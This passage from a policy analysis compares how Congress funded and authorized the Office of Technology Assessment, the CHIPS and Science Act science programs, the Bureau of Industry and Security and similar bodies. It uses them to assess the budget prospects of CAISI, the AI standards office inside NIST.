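### The Office of Technology Assessment kept its statute and lost everything else

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to give its members independent advice on new technologies. The office answered only to Congress. Its annual appropriation rose from $2 million in FY1974, its first, to $21.3 million in FY1995. Over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

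The Office of Technology Assessment's statute offered more protection than any of the pending CAISI bills. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set the office's policies and chose its director for a term of up to six years. The board could subpoena witnesses, and federal agencies had to supply information when the office asked for it.

None of this helped the office when Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and looked for spending to cut. They argued that other bodies could do its work, and the Senate Republican Policy Committee suggested the Congressional Research Service, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Other critics said that the office's reports were slow, expensive or biased, though many members considered them authoritative. As early as 1979, the chair of the Senate subcommittee that funded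 the office said he was "troubled" by repeated questions from colleagues about its value.

Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) $3.6 million for FY1996 to cover its closure. The office shut on 29 September 1995, when it had 143 full-time staff, according to an OTA notice (1996). Congress never repealed the statute, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, less than a fifth of the 1995 budget after adjusting for inflation, but the final law provided nothing.

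Some of OTA's work later resumed at GAO. Congress directed GAO to do technology assessments from FY2002, and GAO had produced 16 by 2019. That year it set up a science and technology office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. As an existing agency with broad powers and a steady budget, GAO could take on the work while OTA's own statute went unused. CAISI similarly began inside an existing agency, NIST.

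OTA was also easier for a hostile Congress to close than CAISI would be, because OTA had its own line in the spending law. If appropriators dropped the sentence about CAISI, NIST could lawfully keep paying for the office from its lump sum. Congress would have to forbid the spending in the text of the act to be sure of closing CAISI.

CAISI could face the same charge of duplication that helped close OTA. Security agencies are setting up their own classified cyber tests, and a future appropriator could ask why the government also needs CAISI's. CAISI's best answer would be its public work on standards and on foreign models, which is another reason the halt to its publications was damaging.

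### The CHIPS and Science Act promised more than Congress paid

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided money directly for the semiconductor industry but mostly just authorized its science programs, which then had to compete for annual appropriations, as the Bipartisan Policy Center explains.

The CHIPS and Science Act authorized a combined $22.4 billion for NIST, NSF and the Energy Department's Office of Science for FY2023, the first fiscal year after it passed. Congress provided $19.6 billion, about 12 percent less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. NIST's funding for its own programs has fallen since then.

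NSF's shortfall against its authorized funding has grown every year since FY2024. The table compares the authorized sums with enacted totals from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) and, for FY2027, with the figure in the Senate committee's bill.

| NSF | Authorized | Provided | Gap | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | $6.6 billion | 58% |
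| FY2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | $7.6 billion | 54% |
| FY2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | $9.1 billion | 49% |
| FY2027 (Senate bill) | $18.9 billion | $8.8 billion | $10.1 billion | 47% |

The president's FY2027 request is even lower, at $4.0 billion, 79 percent below the authorized sum. Smaller programs in the act received even less of their authorized funding. The act authorized $10 billion through FY2027 for regional technology hubs, an average of $2 billion a year, but the FY2026 spending law provided $41 million, according to Federal Budget IQ.

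Congress also passed laws in 2002, 2007 and 2010 that authorized large increases for NSF, and appropriations fell short of the authorized levels each time. The Congressional Research Service calculated that, after inflation, NSF's funding was only $195 million higher in FY2025 than in FY2003. These shortfalls occurred even though NSF has had a permanent statute since 1950 and has universities in every state to lobby for it.

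These figures show that an authorized sum is a poor guide to what an office will receive, so CAISI might not get the $20 million a year that H.R. 9363, the House bill to establish it, would authorize. If appropriators treated CAISI as they treated NSF in FY2026, it would get 49 percent of that, or $9.8 million, which is roughly what it gets now. If they treated it like ARPA-H, it would get $60 million.

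### An established bureau in CAISI's own spending bill

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in the same department as NIST and is funded by the same bill. It enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. It received $235 million for FY2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The Senate's FY2027 bill would give it $414.2 million. That increase of $179.2 million, or 76 percent, is about 18 times CAISI's current ceiling.

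Statute gives BIS several advantages. Companies need its permission to export certain goods, and it has to process their applications and investigate violations whether or not an administration is interested. It also has its own paragraph in the spending bill. In the FY2027 text before Congress, that paragraph cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so readers can tell what the money is for without checking an explanatory statement. When appropriators want stricter controls on chips, they can pay for more people to enforce them.

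Pressure from members of both parties for tighter limits on chip sales to China has also helped. A scandal over the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, intensified that pressure in November 2026, as Lau and colleagues describe. The scandal probably explains little of the proposed increase, because the story broke only two weeks before the committee released its bill.

Statutory duties alone do not produce increases like this one. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is funded in the same spending bill and has had a statute since 1976. Its budget was about $8 million in FY2025 and FY2026, which is less than CAISI's ceiling, and the administration has requested the same amount for FY2027. Like CAISI, the office mainly produces advice and analysis, whereas BIS has a caseload, which gives its supporters a measurable reason to ask for more staff.

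### Which of these bodies CAISI resembles

The table compares CAISI with the four smaller or newer bodies. It leaves out NSF and BIS because they were large, established agencies before the events described here.

| | Early funding | Money and statute | Presidential backing | Organized supporters | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-H | $1 billion | Money came 9 months earlier | Strong under Biden; Trump wants a cut | Patient groups, researchers, companies | $1.5 billion in FY2026 |
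| National Cyber Director | $21 million | Statute came 10½ months earlier | Part of the White House | Senators and an expert commission | Operating |
| OTA | $2 million | Statute came at least 8 months earlier | Little relevance, since it served Congress | Members and committees that used its reports | Closed since 1995 |
| NAIRR pilot | Up to $30 million in FY2026 | No statute after three years | Launched by Biden; continued under Trump | Researchers and technology trade groups | Still a pilot |
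| CAISI | Up to $10 million | No statute 33 months after its first money | Kept by Trump, who wants to increase its funding | AI companies and advocacy groups | Operating under an acting head |

The order in which money and statute arrived seems to have mattered less than who wanted the body to succeed. ARPA-H got its money first and the national cyber director's office got its statute first, but each had both within a year. In each case, a president wanted the office to work, influential members of Congress kept pressing for the missing money or statute, and Congress included it in a large bill that was going to pass anyway. CAISI has had supporters in both parties since 2024, but no president has made its statute a priority, and congressional leaders have not yet attached one to a larger bill.

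These few cases cannot prove a general rule. They are well documented partly because something unusual happened to them, and they differ in size, purpose and political period as well as in how Congress funded them. The selection also favors bodies that survived. An office that received one small allocation and disappeared from the next year's explanatory statement would leave little trace, and there may be many such offices. If so, the NAIRR pilot and CAISI make funding without a statute look safer than it is.

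The cases are more useful for identifying CAISI's weaknesses, and the most important may be its lack of a broad constituency. ARPA-H has only about 132 staff, so most of its $1.5 billion goes to outside teams. It says it has worked with hundreds of them, and they have a reason to defend its budget. CAISI gives out no comparable funding, and the AI companies that support it could become less supportive after a few unwelcome findings. In this respect CAISI is closer to OTA, which mainly provided expert advice to users who did not depend on it for money.

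Its size is another weakness. When Congress was deciding how much to give ARPA-H, some people argued that an untested agency should start small and grow if it succeeded. The Congressional Research Service pointed to the danger of starting too small. Some observers thought that the Homeland Security Department's own agency modeled on DARPA had disappointed partly because it had too little money. An underfunded office has trouble producing the results that would justify an increase.
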